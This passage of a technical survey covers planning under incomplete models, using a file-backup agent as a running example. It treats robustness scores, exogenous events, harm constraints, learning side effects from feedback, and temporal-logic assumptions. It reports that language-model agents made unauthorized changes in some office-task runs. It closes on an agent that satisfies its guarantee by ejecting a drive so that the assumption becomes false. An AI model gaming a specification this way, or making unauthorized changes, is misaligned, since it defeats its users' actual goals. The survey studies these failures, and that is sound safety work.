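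A more useful catch-all specifies what the action cannot do. Suppose "backup" may change *copy* and *fail* in any way but never changes *orig*. The outcomes in the last four rows remain, and none is harmful. The agent can repeat the backup when it is back in s0, delete the original when it observes a copy and no failure, and stop when *fail* is true. This plan is strong-cyclic but not strong, because the backup may change nothing every time it runs.

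The proof that the file survives now depends on the list for "delete original", a correct reading of *copy*, and the claim that the backup tool never alters the original, rather than on how the backup turns out. The interrupted backup would violate that claim, but the designer can guard against this, for instance by giving the tool read-only access to the original. A list over these three variables, however long, can't include effects that they don't represent, such as the tool filling up somebody else's disk.

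### Conditions that retrying cannot change

"Backup may fail" can describe two situations. The connection may drop at random, so each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Or the target disk may be too small, in which case every attempt fails. In the second situation the action is deterministic, but the designer did not know the size of the disk.

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, make this distinction with a robot that carries light and heavy balls between rooms. Its gripper may have an internal fault that stops it lifting heavy balls, and nobody can find out before the robot runs the plan. Attempts to lift heavy balls will either all succeed or all fail.

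Suppose the designer puts the probability of failure at 0.7. If the attempts fail independently, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.30 for one attempt, 0.51 for two and about 0.66 for three. If 0.7 is instead the designer's degree of belief that the gripper has the fault, the probability of success is 0.30 however often the robot tries.

The distinction matters for strong-cyclic plans because they assume fairness, which is reasonable for the unreliable connection but not for the disk that is too small. The planner cannot determine from the outcome list which case applies.

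A better model puts the unknown condition in the initial state. The agent then starts either with a large enough disk or without one, and none of its actions changes which situation it is in. If disk size is the only possible cause of failure, the agent can infer from one failed attempt that it needs another disk. In practice, the agent may face both lasting obstacles like this one and accidents, which are failures that do not recur. One failed attempt then leaves it unsure which occurred. Thielscher's theory allows for both and treats them separately.

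### Scoring a plan across possible models

Nguyen and colleagues observe that designers who cannot complete a model can often say where it may be incomplete. In their method, the designer annotates each action with its possible preconditions and the facts it might make true or false. Each annotation has a weight between 0 and 1, the designer's estimate of the probability that it is real, with ½ as the default. Each choice of which annotations to accept gives one complete model, called a completion, so K annotations give 2^K completions.

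The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over all completions D in which π succeeds.

If the annotations are independent, Pr(D) is the product of the weight of each annotation D accepts and one minus the weight of each annotation D rejects.

Their small example has two actions and three annotations. If we give its abstract facts concrete names, it could describe an agent that wants a copy of a file and plans to run "remote backup" and then "sync". "Remote backup" makes a copy but may need a key file, which the agent does not have. "Sync" may also make a copy, and may delete the key file. The last two columns give the probability of each completion when all weights are ½, and when the weight for "needs the key" is 0.9.

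| "Remote backup" needs the key | "Sync" makes a copy | "Sync" deletes the key | Plan | All weights ½ | Key weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| yes | yes | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| yes | no | yes | fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| yes | no | no | fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| no | yes | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| no | yes | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
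| no | no | yes | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| no | no | no | succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |

The plan fails only if the backup needs the key and "sync" makes no copy. Its robustness is 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75 with equal weights, and 1 − 0.9 × ½ = 0.55 if the key is probably necessary (weight 0.9). It doesn't matter whether "sync" deletes the key, since there is no key to delete.

These scores assume that an action whose precondition is false does nothing and lets the plan continue. Nguyen and colleagues adopt this convention so that adding a second action can make a plan more robust. If a failed action ended the plan, as in the usual treatment, the first two rows would also count as failures, and the scores would fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The assumption that a failed action has no effect would be false for a backup tool that damages files when its key is missing.

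To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues turn every annotation into a hidden fact whose truth value never changes. A planner for uncertain initial states then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability, without observing anything on the way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this probability equals the plan's robustness in the annotated model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with an existing planner, Probabilistic-FF. In one test, robots load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. Each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 probability of being unable to lift the containers. Robots from the same manufacturer share any fault, so using the same robots again doesn't help, but a plan that brings in robots from k manufacturers has robustness 1 − 0.7^k. With five manufacturers available, the planner found a 48-action plan for a threshold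 of 0.3 in about 246 seconds, and a 66-action plan for 0.4 in about 551 seconds. The longer plan used all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough by the formula (Nguyen and colleagues say three). All five give a robustness of only 0.83, so no plan could meet a threshold of 0.9.

In the other test, satellites take pictures with instruments whose lenses may be defective. With five lens materials and a robustness threshold of 0.7, the planner found no plan within its 15-minute limit, although one with robustness 0.7075 exists. The method also had difficulty when a program added annotations at random to standard planning problems, because the planner then had fewer ways to improve a plan while building it. The results support the approach where there are obvious backups to add, but they all come from planning problems on a computer. They show how well the planner optimizes the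 score, not whether designers annotate the right places or choose accurate weights.

The annotations are also a finite list, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real model is one of the completions. If the gripper also drops wet balls and nobody has annotated this, no completion contains the fault, and a plan with a robustness of 1 can still fail. Let q be the probability that the real model is among the completions, and suppose the weights are right when it is. The plan's real probability of success is then at least q × R(π). With a robustness of 0.83 and a q of 0.9, this lower bound is about 0.75, but the designer can't estimate q from the annotated model.

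## Events the agent does not cause

The cleanup job in the backup example is an exogenous event, meaning one that the agent's actions do not cause. Planners usually describe an event in the same form as an action, with a precondition and effects, but the agent does not choose it. When the precondition holds, the event may or may not occur. The cleanup job has the precondition *copy*, and its effect is to make *copy* false.

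A designer can include an event in the outcome lists of the agent's actions, treat it as a separate state change between those actions, or give it a probability of occurring in each unit of time.

### The cleanup job as an outcome and as a move

If the designer adds the job's effects to the outcome lists, "backup" in s0 can also lead back to s0, and "delete original" in s1 can also lead to the state in which all three variables are false. The backward rule then rejects "delete original" in s1, and no strong plan remains. A strong-cyclic plan still exists, but it is useless because it only repeats "backup" until an attempt fails.

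In the other version, the designer leaves the outcome lists unchanged and describes the job once, as an event that can occur after any action. The job may do nothing after the agent makes the backup, then remove the copy after the agent deletes the original. The reachable states are the same as in the first version, so the same plan fails.

Events are easier to write as separate moves, because the designer describes each event once instead of adding it to every action. Including events in each action's outcome list lets the designer use an ordinary FOND planner, but the list needs an entry for every combination of independent events, as it does for independent side effects.

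Now suppose the agent can lock the backup folder and the job skips locked folders. The model gets a fourth variable, *locked*, and the event's precondition becomes "*copy* and not *locked*". Locking the folder, backing up, and then deleting the original if the backup succeeded is a strong plan, because the event's precondition is never true. If the agent instead locks the folder after the backup, the plan is only strong-cyclic, because the job may remove the copy before the agent locks the folder, and may do so on every attempt.

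### Events with probabilities

*Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 1994) describes a planner that finds this kind of protection by itself. Each event has a precondition and a fixed probability of occurring in each time unit when the precondition holds. In the paper's example, a package has to travel by taxi and plane from the post office in Pittsburgh to the one in Seattle. An unprotected package at an airport gets lost with probability 0.1 per hour, and a taxi moves to the other location in its city with probability 0.2 per hour.

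The planner starts with a plan that would work if no events occurred. It then builds a Bayesian network, a graph of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, and searches for chains of events that could break the plan. It can repair a weak point by adding a branch that recovers after the event, adding steps that make the event's precondition false, or rearranging the plan so that the event has less time to occur. It continues until the probability of success reaches a chosen threshold.

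The initial plan in the example has two weak points. It sends the Seattle taxi from the post office to the airport after the plane lands, six hours into the plan. The probability that the taxi has already moved to the airport by then is 0.477, and if it has, the planned drive is impossible. The planner adds a branch that skips the drive in that case. The package also has a 0.1 probability of getting lost while the taxi is on its way. No action recovers a lost package, so the planner prevents the loss by putting the package in an airport locker until the taxi arrives.

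Blythe's planner produces a probability of success rather than a guarantee. That probability may be too high, because finding every sequence of events that could make a plan fail is NP-hard, and his program looks for only some of them.

### Moving between safe states

Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, use no probabilities. Each action has one outcome, and all the uncertainty comes from events. In one of their two test domains, an underwater robot collects samples on a grid, and any ship that enters its cell destroys it. In the other, based on the video game Perestroika, an agent has to cross platforms to collect items. The platforms shrink from large to medium to small, then vanish and later reappear, and the agent dies if it is standing on one that vanishes.

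A state is a dead end if the agent cannot reach its goal from there even with the help of events. A state is safe if events alone cannot lead from it to a dead end. The underwater robot is safe in a cell that no ship can enter. A robust plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches its goal whichever events occur.

The possible events depend on the assumption that the agent and the world take turns. After each action, any set of independent events may occur, meaning events that do not interfere with each other's preconditions or effects. A platform can therefore shrink by only one size per turn.

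To find robust plans, the planner tracks the facts that events may have made true or false. It assumes the worst, so a fact that may have become true can trigger further events, and a fact that may have become false cannot support an action.

The agent first looks for a robust plan for the whole task. If there is none, it looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row, then at most two, and so on up to a limit. It executes the longest stretch of this plan that is certain to succeed and end in a safe state, then observes the world and repeats the process. If no such stretch exists, it searches for another robust route to the next safe state, and if that fails, it waits for a turn. An agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a dead end in the model, but it may wait forever.

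Chrpa and colleagues ran the method 100 times on each of 12 problems, and it succeeded every time. They compared it with an agent that ignored events while planning and replanned when its next action became impossible. That agent succeeded in 49 to 98 runs on each problem involving ships, but in only 1 to 24 on each problem involving platforms. They also translated the problems for a FOND planner, which solved one of the 12 within its 30-minute limit.

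The method needs a human expert to describe the safe states, and it can fail on solvable problems. If three shrinking platforms lie in a row, the last may vanish as the agent reaches it, so no robust plan crosses all three. A strong-cyclic plan can cross them by waiting on the first platform for a good moment and stepping back if that platform gets too small.

*On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena* (Chrpa, Pilát and Med, 2021) removes both limitations for events that other events can reverse, such as a ship sailing back and forth. Its planner accepts a dangerous stretch of actions only if the world can reach a state from which the agent would finish it in time. From that state, any event that could block the i-th action must take at least i − 1 turns to become possible. If the j-th action takes the agent out of reach of a fatal event, that event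 must take at least j turns to become possible.

The agent waits in a safe state until these conditions hold. The claim that they eventually will is a fairness assumption about events rather than outcomes. It requires every applicable set of independent events to have a chance of occurring. The wait can be long. In one task with three ships, the plan had 29 actions, but the agent needed 136 steps on average.

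The new method completed all 16 test tasks. The 2020 method completed five, got stuck in eight and found no plan for three. However, Chrpa and colleagues chose only tasks that have a plan of the new kind, so the comparison shows that the older method has gaps but not how often they matter.

### Robust plans under any sequence of events

In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, Chrpa and Karpas (2024) call the assumptions behind both methods strong. Actions and events may take different amounts of time, so a ship could cross several cells while the robot crosses one. Fairness may also not hold. Their own definition allows any finite sequence of events before the first action, between actions and after the last one.

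Let δ(S) be the set of states that events alone can reach from the states in S, including S itself. As each action has one outcome, γ(s, a) is here a single state. For an initial state I and actions a₁, …, aₙ, they define

S₀ = δ({I}) and Sᵢ = δ({γ(s, aᵢ) : s ∈ Sᵢ₋₁}).

The sequence is a robust plan if the precondition of each aᵢ holds in every state in Sᵢ₋₁ and the goal holds in every state in Sₙ.

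To apply this to the backup agent, we must assume that "backup" always produces a copy. S₀ contains only s0, because there is no copy to remove yet. S₁ contains both s1 and s0, because the cleanup job may have run. "Delete original" requires *copy*, which is false in s0, so the plan is not robust. If the agent locks the folder first, the job can never run, so each set contains one state and the plan is robust. If the backup can fail, no fixed sequence that includes the deletion is robust, because the agent cannot choose its next action based on the result.

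Chrpa and Karpas give two ways to check whether a plan is robust. The exact one turns the check into a planning problem in which the solver searches for events that make a precondition of the next action, or the final goal, false. The plan is robust if the solver proves that no such events exist. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

The approximate check runs in polynomial time. When an event may have changed a variable, the check keeps both the old and the new value, and it rejects any action whose precondition mentions a variable with two possible values. It approves only robust plans, but it can reject some of them. For example, a ship with fuel for two moves can't reach a distant cell, but the check still counts a full tank as possible after each move, so it treats the whole lane as dangerous.

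They tested these methods on 18 problems that have robust plans. The problems came from the original ship domain, a version in which the robot can dive under ships, and a domain in which service robots carry fragile items. A standard planner that ignored events happened to produce robust plans for eight of the problems. The two checks agreed on all 18. A search designed to find robust plans solved every problem, but the slowest took 863 seconds, whereas planning and checking took less than 0.3 seconds.

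That search uses the approximate check, so it can miss solutions. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) replaces the check with an exact test of which variables events can have changed. Chrpa and Karpas added 12 problems, some with ships short of fuel and others with dogs on leashes that may bite the agent. The older search reported all 12 as unsolvable, although nine have solutions. The new methods classified all 12 correctly. The older search missed usable plans, but it never accepted an unsafe one.

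Allowing any sequence of events also leaves some problems without a robust plan. In the original ship domain, a robot that has to cross a lane has no such plan, because a ship may arrive at any time. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas let the agent wait for a condition before each action, for instance until the ship has left the area for good. This makes more problems solvable but requires the fairness assumption again.

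### What the event models presuppose

All of these models require a complete list of event types with correct preconditions. They differ in their assumptions about how many events occur and when.

| Event model | Events allowed between two actions | Assumption about timing | What the planner establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events folded into outcome lists | the combinations that the designer listed | fairness, for strong-cyclic plans | a strong or strong-cyclic plan |
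| Blythe | any, each with its own probability | known durations and a constant probability per time unit | an estimated probability of success |
| Chrpa and colleagues, 2020 | one set of independent events | turn-taking | no dead end |
| Chrpa and colleagues, 2021 | one set of independent events | turn-taking and fairness | no dead end, and the goal eventually |
| Chrpa and Karpas, robust plans | any finite sequence | none | the goal |

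The plan that locks the folder, backs up the original and then deletes it works no matter when or how often cleanup runs. But it can fail if a type of event that is not on the list occurs, such as a disk failure that destroys the copy in the locked folder. If the disk fails after the deletion, the file is lost, and nothing in the table protects against that.

The guarantee against harm also fails if the list of events is complete but a precondition is wrong. For example, the model may assume that the cleanup job respects locks when the job actually runs with administrator rights and ignores them. A robust plan is still safe if an event can happen in fewer situations than the model assumes, such as when the job also skips recent files, just as a strong plan is still safe if the model includes a superfluous outcome. But the same error can defeat a plan that waits for an event, because an agent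 may wait forever for a ship to leave if something the model omits is holding it in port.

The methods based on turn-taking assume a limit on how many events can occur between two actions, and they lose their guarantee against dead ends if more occur. Within that limit, an agent that steps onto a large platform has time to step off again. If the agent is so slow that the platform shrinks twice and then vanishes during one step, the agent dies on a stretch that the planner had accepted as robust. Chrpa and Karpas's robust plans don't depend on such a limit.

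An agent can stay safe even when its model is wrong only about the timing of events. If the ships keep to a pattern that always blocks the lane, the 2021 method's agent stays in its safe state and never reaches the goal. In Blythe's model, a timing error makes the probability wrong. If the cleanup job runs exactly every ten hours, a designer might give it a probability of 0.1 per hour. The model then gives a copy left unlocked for an hour a 0.9 chance of surviving, but its survival depends entirely on whether the job is due in that hour.

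### Too many events to list

Outside a test grid, the list of possible events may be too long for strong planning to be worthwhile. Chrpa and colleagues partly accept this objection, writing in 2020 that strong and strong-cyclic planning over events may be feasible "only for toy problems", and that maximising the chance of success may work better in worlds with few safe states. They also note that FF-Replan, a planner that ignores uncertainty and replans after surprises, unofficially won the probabilistic track of a 2006 planning competition. As the platform results show, though, replanning is a poor substitute for strong planning when one mistake is fatal.

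One reply to the objection is that most events are irrelevant to any particular plan. Blythe's program considers only events that can change a fact the plan relies on, or that make such an event possible. Chrpa and Karpas prove that a robust plan needs to protect only the variables in the next action's precondition and, at the end, those in the goal. They also show that an action that does not help enable any event cannot expose new variables to change, and their 2026 planner uses this result to skip checks. On the largest service-robot problem, the planner settled every remaining case with quick estimates of which variables events could have changed, while a simpler version had to solve more than 30,000 planning problems.

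Relevance also narrows the designer's task. For the backup plan, the designer needs to know only what can change *orig*, *copy* or *locked*, so a new job in the printer queue does not matter. When something unexpected happens during execution, an agent can also check whether it changes any of these. But the planner can dismiss an event as irrelevant only if someone has described its effects. It cannot assess the disk failure, which is highly relevant but missing from the list.

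## Harms that the model's state variables cannot express

A designer who learns that disks can fail can add the failure to the backup model as an event that makes *copy* false. The partial copy is harder to add, because no variable records whether a copy is complete. If *copy* means only that a file with the right name exists, a run with a partial copy looks like this:

| Moment | What is on the disk | State in the model | Harm condition |
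|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the original | s0 | false |
| After "backup" | the original and half a copy | s1 | false |
| After "delete original" | half a copy | s3 | false |

The map h sends a disk with a whole copy and a disk with half a copy to the same state, s3. Any formula over the three variables has one truth value in s3, so however the designer rewrites the harm condition (not *orig* and not *copy*), it will count both disks as harmful or neither. If the designer changes the condition to "not *orig*", the planner avoids the loss, but it also rules out every deletion of the original, which is how the agent frees space.

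The designer needs a fourth variable, *complete*, which is true if the copy contains the whole file. "Backup" then gets a third outcome, in which *copy* is true and *complete* is false, and the harm condition becomes "not *orig* and not *complete*". The planner now rules out deleting the original after a partial copy and has the agent repeat the backup instead, which makes the plan strong-cyclic. The agent must also be able to observe *complete*.

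### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) build harm conditions into a planner. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the backup agent, a software agent has to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

The planner assumes, as in classical planning, that the agent knows the initial state completely and that nothing else changes the world. A user can impose two kinds of constraint. The agent must never break a "dont-disturb" constraint, such as "every file is on tape or still on the disk". It may break a "restore" constraint temporarily if it tidies up by the end, for instance by recompressing files that it had to uncompress.

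Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. Let c be one instance of a constraint, such as the tape constraint applied to a single file. For every c that holds in W₀:

- "dont-disturb" requires c to hold in each of W₁, …, Wₙ;
- "restore" requires c to hold in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires c to be false.

Both definitions use the initial state as the reference point, so the agent does not have to repair existing problems. If it must keep someone's files private and one of them is already public, it can leave that file public. The constraints cannot conflict with one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. When a constraint conflicts with the goal, "dont-disturb" overrides the goal and the goal overrides "restore".

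Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each "dont-disturb" constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false, it breaks the constraint whenever Q is false. Deleting the file paper.tex therefore breaks the tape constraint unless paper.tex is on tape. Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If the planner finds a possible violation, it can respond in four ways:

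- disavow it, if the effect was already true in the initial state;
- confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false first;
- evade it, by making another part of the constraint true, such as by writing the file to tape;
- refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The file paper.tex exists at the start and the deletion always removes it, so the planner can only evade or refuse. If it evades, it archives the file and then deletes it, as the backup agent does, and the plan has the same weakness. If the tape drive writes only half the document and the model has only the fact "on tape", the check finds no violation.

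For "restore" constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbed. It checks the clean-up actions too, since wiping a counter can dirty the floor, and it abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. The final plan may be untidier than necessary, because the planner may already have chosen an action whose mess cannot be undone. Weld and Etzioni write that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, such as an agent that searches compressed mail files and recompresses them afterwards. They attribute this partly to most actions in such settings being reversible. They support the approach with examples and an analysis of running time, but report no measured success rates.

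Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their method requires every action description to state every change the action makes, which they call "unpalatable" but standard. The planner checks only the constraints that someone has written down, and Weld and Etzioni identify a harm that neither of theirs covers, the waste of resources that the agent has to use to some extent. They leave open whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm.

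*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds to the domain model a numerical variable that counts the dangers a plan triggers. A plan qualifies as safe if it reaches the goal and the final count does not exceed a threshold. A danger that no action description mentions never increases the count, so a plan that triggers it can still qualify as safe.

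### Indirect effects

Complete effect lists are hard to write because actions have indirect effects. In Weld and Etzioni's example, moving block A from block B to block C makes "A is on B" false and "B is clear" true. The second effect follows from the first if nothing else is on B. But their planner has no general rules for inferring this, so the designer has to write both effects into the action. The difficulty of representing such indirect effects is called the ramification problem, the counterpart of the qualification problem.

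Suppose the backup model also has a variable *report*, which is true while a weekly report can open the file at its original location. Deleting the original makes *report* false, but a designer thinking only about disk space may list only the change to *orig*. The planner would then wrongly conclude that the plan never breaks the report, even if the harm condition includes "not *report*".

The designer has to check whether each action can change each variable. With 20 actions and 50 variables, that means 1,000 checks, and the answers may depend on the state. If one more variable is added, the designer has to check it against all 20 actions, including those they had considered finished.

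General rules reduce this work. If the model includes the rule that the report works only while the original is in place, a planner that can use such rules can derive the indirect effect of any action that removes the original. But the designer still has to specify how the rule applies. It could mean that deleting the original breaks the report, or that the original cannot be deleted while the report works. Ginsberg and Smith's car example has the same ambiguity, since a potato blocking the exhaust could either stop the engine or be released. Rules relate only variables that the model contains, so the planner cannot use them to discover the partial copy.

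### Learning about side effects from people

Research on negative side effects studies agents whose models are adequate for their task but omit other things their actions affect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes these omissions to the qualification and ramification problems, new environments and differences between users. In one case, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

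Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, note that hand-written planning domains often lack the symbols to represent side effects. Their planner can look for a plan that changes as few facts as possible beyond the goal, or one that leaves other agents able to reach their goals. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver and a raccoon lose access to all three places they may want to reach if the truck drives straight there, but to only one if it cleans up some of the oil on the way. The planner can prefer the second plan because the model records which cells are oily.

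When a model has suitable variables but does not specify which changes are harmful, an agent can learn this from feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tests this with a simulated agent that must push a box across a grid as quickly as possible. Pushing the box over some surfaces, such as a rug, dirties them. The agent's state includes the surface type, but its model has no penalty for dirtying it.

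The agent can ask about individual actions, accept corrections, watch demonstrations, or explore and receive penalties. It uses this information to estimate a penalty for each action in each state, then plans again. The designer sets a limit, called the slack, on how much worse the agent may perform its main task to reduce the penalty. If the side effects are avoidable, an algorithm can compute the smallest slack that avoids them all. It solves the task once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in expected reward.

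Side effects fell substantially after 500 random queries, or after 500 judgments from someone who rejected every harmful action. Corrections needed less feedback but required constant supervision. Demonstrations did not always help, partly because they gave no information about states they did not include.

These results depend on which variables the agent can use. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, not from the surface type, and it became worse at avoiding side effects. The agent could receive conflicting feedback about the same action in situations it could not tell apart. The same problem arose in a driving task when they removed the variables for puddles and nearby pedestrians.

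An alternative is to change the environment, for example by putting a protective sheet over the rug. In the box-pushing simulation, observing at most five runs was enough to choose a change that avoided the side effects without altering the agent's policy. An agent with limited variables did not avoid them with a feedback budget of 500, partly because the test allowed it no slack. Changing the environment requires no new variable in the agent's model, but someone still has to recognise the harm and be able to prevent it.

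In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the agent choose both where to ask for feedback and in what form. Across four simulated domains, this reduced side effects at least as well as the methods they compared it with. They write that it did not substantially affect the agent's main task, but when a robot had to avoid breaking vases, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63, compared with about 54 for an agent with full knowledge of the side effects. They also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. The features the agent learns from already include whether there is a vase and whether the floor has a carpet, so the feedback only supplies penalties for harms that the agent's variables can already express.

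A model of one robot may also omit harms that arise only when several robots act together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers robots that cause little or no harm alone but receive a joint penalty for the harm they cause together. The method estimates each robot's contribution by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that robot had acted differently. Each robot can then learn from its own share of the penalty.

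Agents based on language models also cause side effects while completing their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and checked for changes the user had not authorized. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, where a test of the goal alone would have missed them. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but tasks with other kinds of trap still averaged 8.4%. The figures don't measure how often a planner's domain model lacks a variable.

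### Missing outcomes, missing variables and misstated harm

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list six situations in which a planning goal may fail to exclude a harm. In two of them the fault lies in the model, which may have no vocabulary for the harm or may wrongly show it as impossible. The others mostly concern the people who write the goal. They may not think of the harm, may not know which variable describes it, or may expect the planner to use common sense. For the backup agent, these possibilities reduce to three failures:

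| Failure | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome is missing, although the variables can express it | an interrupted backup leaves all three variables false | test runs that record the existing variables |
| A variable is missing | the model cannot distinguish a partial copy from a whole one | a new kind of measurement |
| The harm condition misstates what people care about | the model includes *complete*, but the harm condition still mentions only *orig* and *copy* | people who examine the plan or its results |

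Testing reveals a missing outcome only if that outcome occurs during a test. If one backup in 1,000 destroys both versions, and the runs are independent, 1,000 test runs have a 63% chance of including such a case and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance.

More test runs do not reveal a partial copy, because its log looks like that of a successful run. Someone has to think of comparing the files. If a program can open some copies but not others, or a person approves of pushing a box in one place but objects to it in another, the model may be missing a relevant variable. This inconsistency does not identify the variable, and careless feedback can also produce it. If the tool truncates every file in the same way, there may be no inconsistency.

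Better sensing cannot correct a misstated harm condition. In their 2020 overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe a scratch it made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable. Similarly, if *complete* is in the outcome lists but not in the goal or the harm condition, the backup agent can observe that the copy is partial and still delete the original.

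Correcting the harm condition requires information from people, who can approve or reject actions or inspect a plan before the agent runs it. Inspection may also catch harmful effects for which the model has no variable. Klassen and colleagues note that a user choosing between several plans may reject one because of such an effect. Reviewing actions and plans takes effort, and a user who does not know that the backup tool can truncate files has no reason to reject the plan.

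## Environment assumptions: stating them and detecting their violation

Inspecting the backup model can reveal missing outcomes, events and variables, but it cannot show that none are left. A designer can still write down environment assumptions, which are explicit statements of how the world must behave for the guarantee to hold, and have a program check them while the plan runs.

### The guarantee as an implication

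A strong plan guarantees that the agent reaches its goal if every change the agent observes is on the outcome list. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such guarantees exactly. It adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic, and each formula is true or false of an execution, which is the full sequence of states and actions.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p, p ∧ q, p ∨ q | not p; p and q; p or q |
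| p → q | if p, then q (false only when p is true and q is false) |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |

The symbols can be combined. For example, GF p means that every step has a later step at which p is true, so p is true infinitely often.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, give the example of a robot that either stays in room 1 or ends up in room 4 when it tries to move from room 1:

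G((room1 ∧ move) → X(room1 ∨ room4)).

Any outcome list translates into a formula of this shape. For the two steps of the backup plan, the assumption is

C = G((s0 ∧ backup) → X(s1 ∨ s2)) ∧ G((s1 ∧ delete) → X s3).

If the agent starts in s0, follows the plan and can carry out its actions, then C → F goal and C → G ¬harm both hold, where "harm" means that neither *orig* nor *copy* is true. An execution ends when the plan does, so G covers only the steps up to that point. If the disk with the only copy fails the next day, neither guarantee is broken.

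An implication is also true whenever its left side is false. When a power cut interrupts the backup and destroys the file, C is false, so both implications are still true, but neither helps the user.

A strong-cyclic plan needs a second assumption, fairness, which is harder to state correctly. The usual informal definition is that an action taken infinitely often has each of its outcomes infinitely often. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) show in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* that this is too weak. In their example, an agent wants two coins to show heads. It picks up both coins, flips one and then the other, and starts again unless both show heads. If the results alternate between heads–tails and tails–heads, each coin lands both ways infinitely often, so the execution counts as fair, but the agent never gets two heads.

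The remedy is to require fairness separately for each action in each state. In the form that Aminof and colleagues use, the assumption is

GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X s′), for every state s, action a and listed outcome s′.

The alternating coins violate this definition of fairness because the agent flips the second coin infinitely often while the first shows heads, but those flips never land heads. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a policy with one action per state is strong-cyclic exactly when all its fair executions reach the goal.

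### What a finite run can refute

One observation is enough to refute C. If the agent runs "backup" in s0 and then finds that all three variables are false, C does not hold in that execution, whatever happens afterwards.

A finite run can neither refute nor confirm fairness. If a backup has failed 1,000 times, the next attempt may still succeed, and successes and failures may both recur forever after that, so the 1,000 failures could be the start of a fair execution. D'Ippolito and colleagues use this fact in their proof to extend an arbitrary finite run into a fair one. Conversely, after 1,000 attempts with any mix of successes and failures, one of the two outcomes may never occur again.

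Probabilities help detect a violated assumption only if the designer specifies a number. Aminof and colleagues (2020) note that whether a plan succeeds with probability one depends on which outcomes have non-zero probability, not on how large those probabilities are. A success rate of one in a billion is enough for the guarantee, and no practical number of failures would be strong evidence against a rate that low. If the designer instead assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of at least 0.3, then 20 failures in a row have a probability below one in 1,000. Such a run is a good reason to doubt the assumption, though it does not refute it.

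The designer can also replace fairness with a bound, such as "at least one of any ten consecutive backup attempts succeeds". Ten failures in a row would show that the bound is false. Under this bound, retrying the backup until it works is a strong plan, with at most ten backup attempts and one deletion. But the bound can be false even when fairness holds. For example, a connection with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 3% of the time.

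The guarantee against harm doesn't depend on fairness, so an agent that reads every state correctly can always detect a violation of the guarantee's assumption, though perhaps too late.

### Satisfying a guarantee by breaking its assumption

Once the assumption and the goal are both formulas, a designer can combine them into one formula and give it to a synthesis program, which looks for a strategy that makes it true however the environment responds. The obvious combination, "assumption → goal", has a well-known defect, because the agent can make the implication true by making the assumption false.

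Suppose the backup agent writes to an external drive. The model has a new variable, *connected*, and a new action, "eject", which makes *connected* false. The designer worries that someone may unplug the drive and adds the assumption that it stays connected. The formula is

G *connected* → F(*copy* ∧ ¬*orig*).

The agent can satisfy this formula by ejecting the drive and stopping. This makes the assumption false, so the implication is true even though no copy exists. Ejecting takes one step, while backing up and deleting takes at least two, so a program that favors short solutions will return the ejecting strategy.

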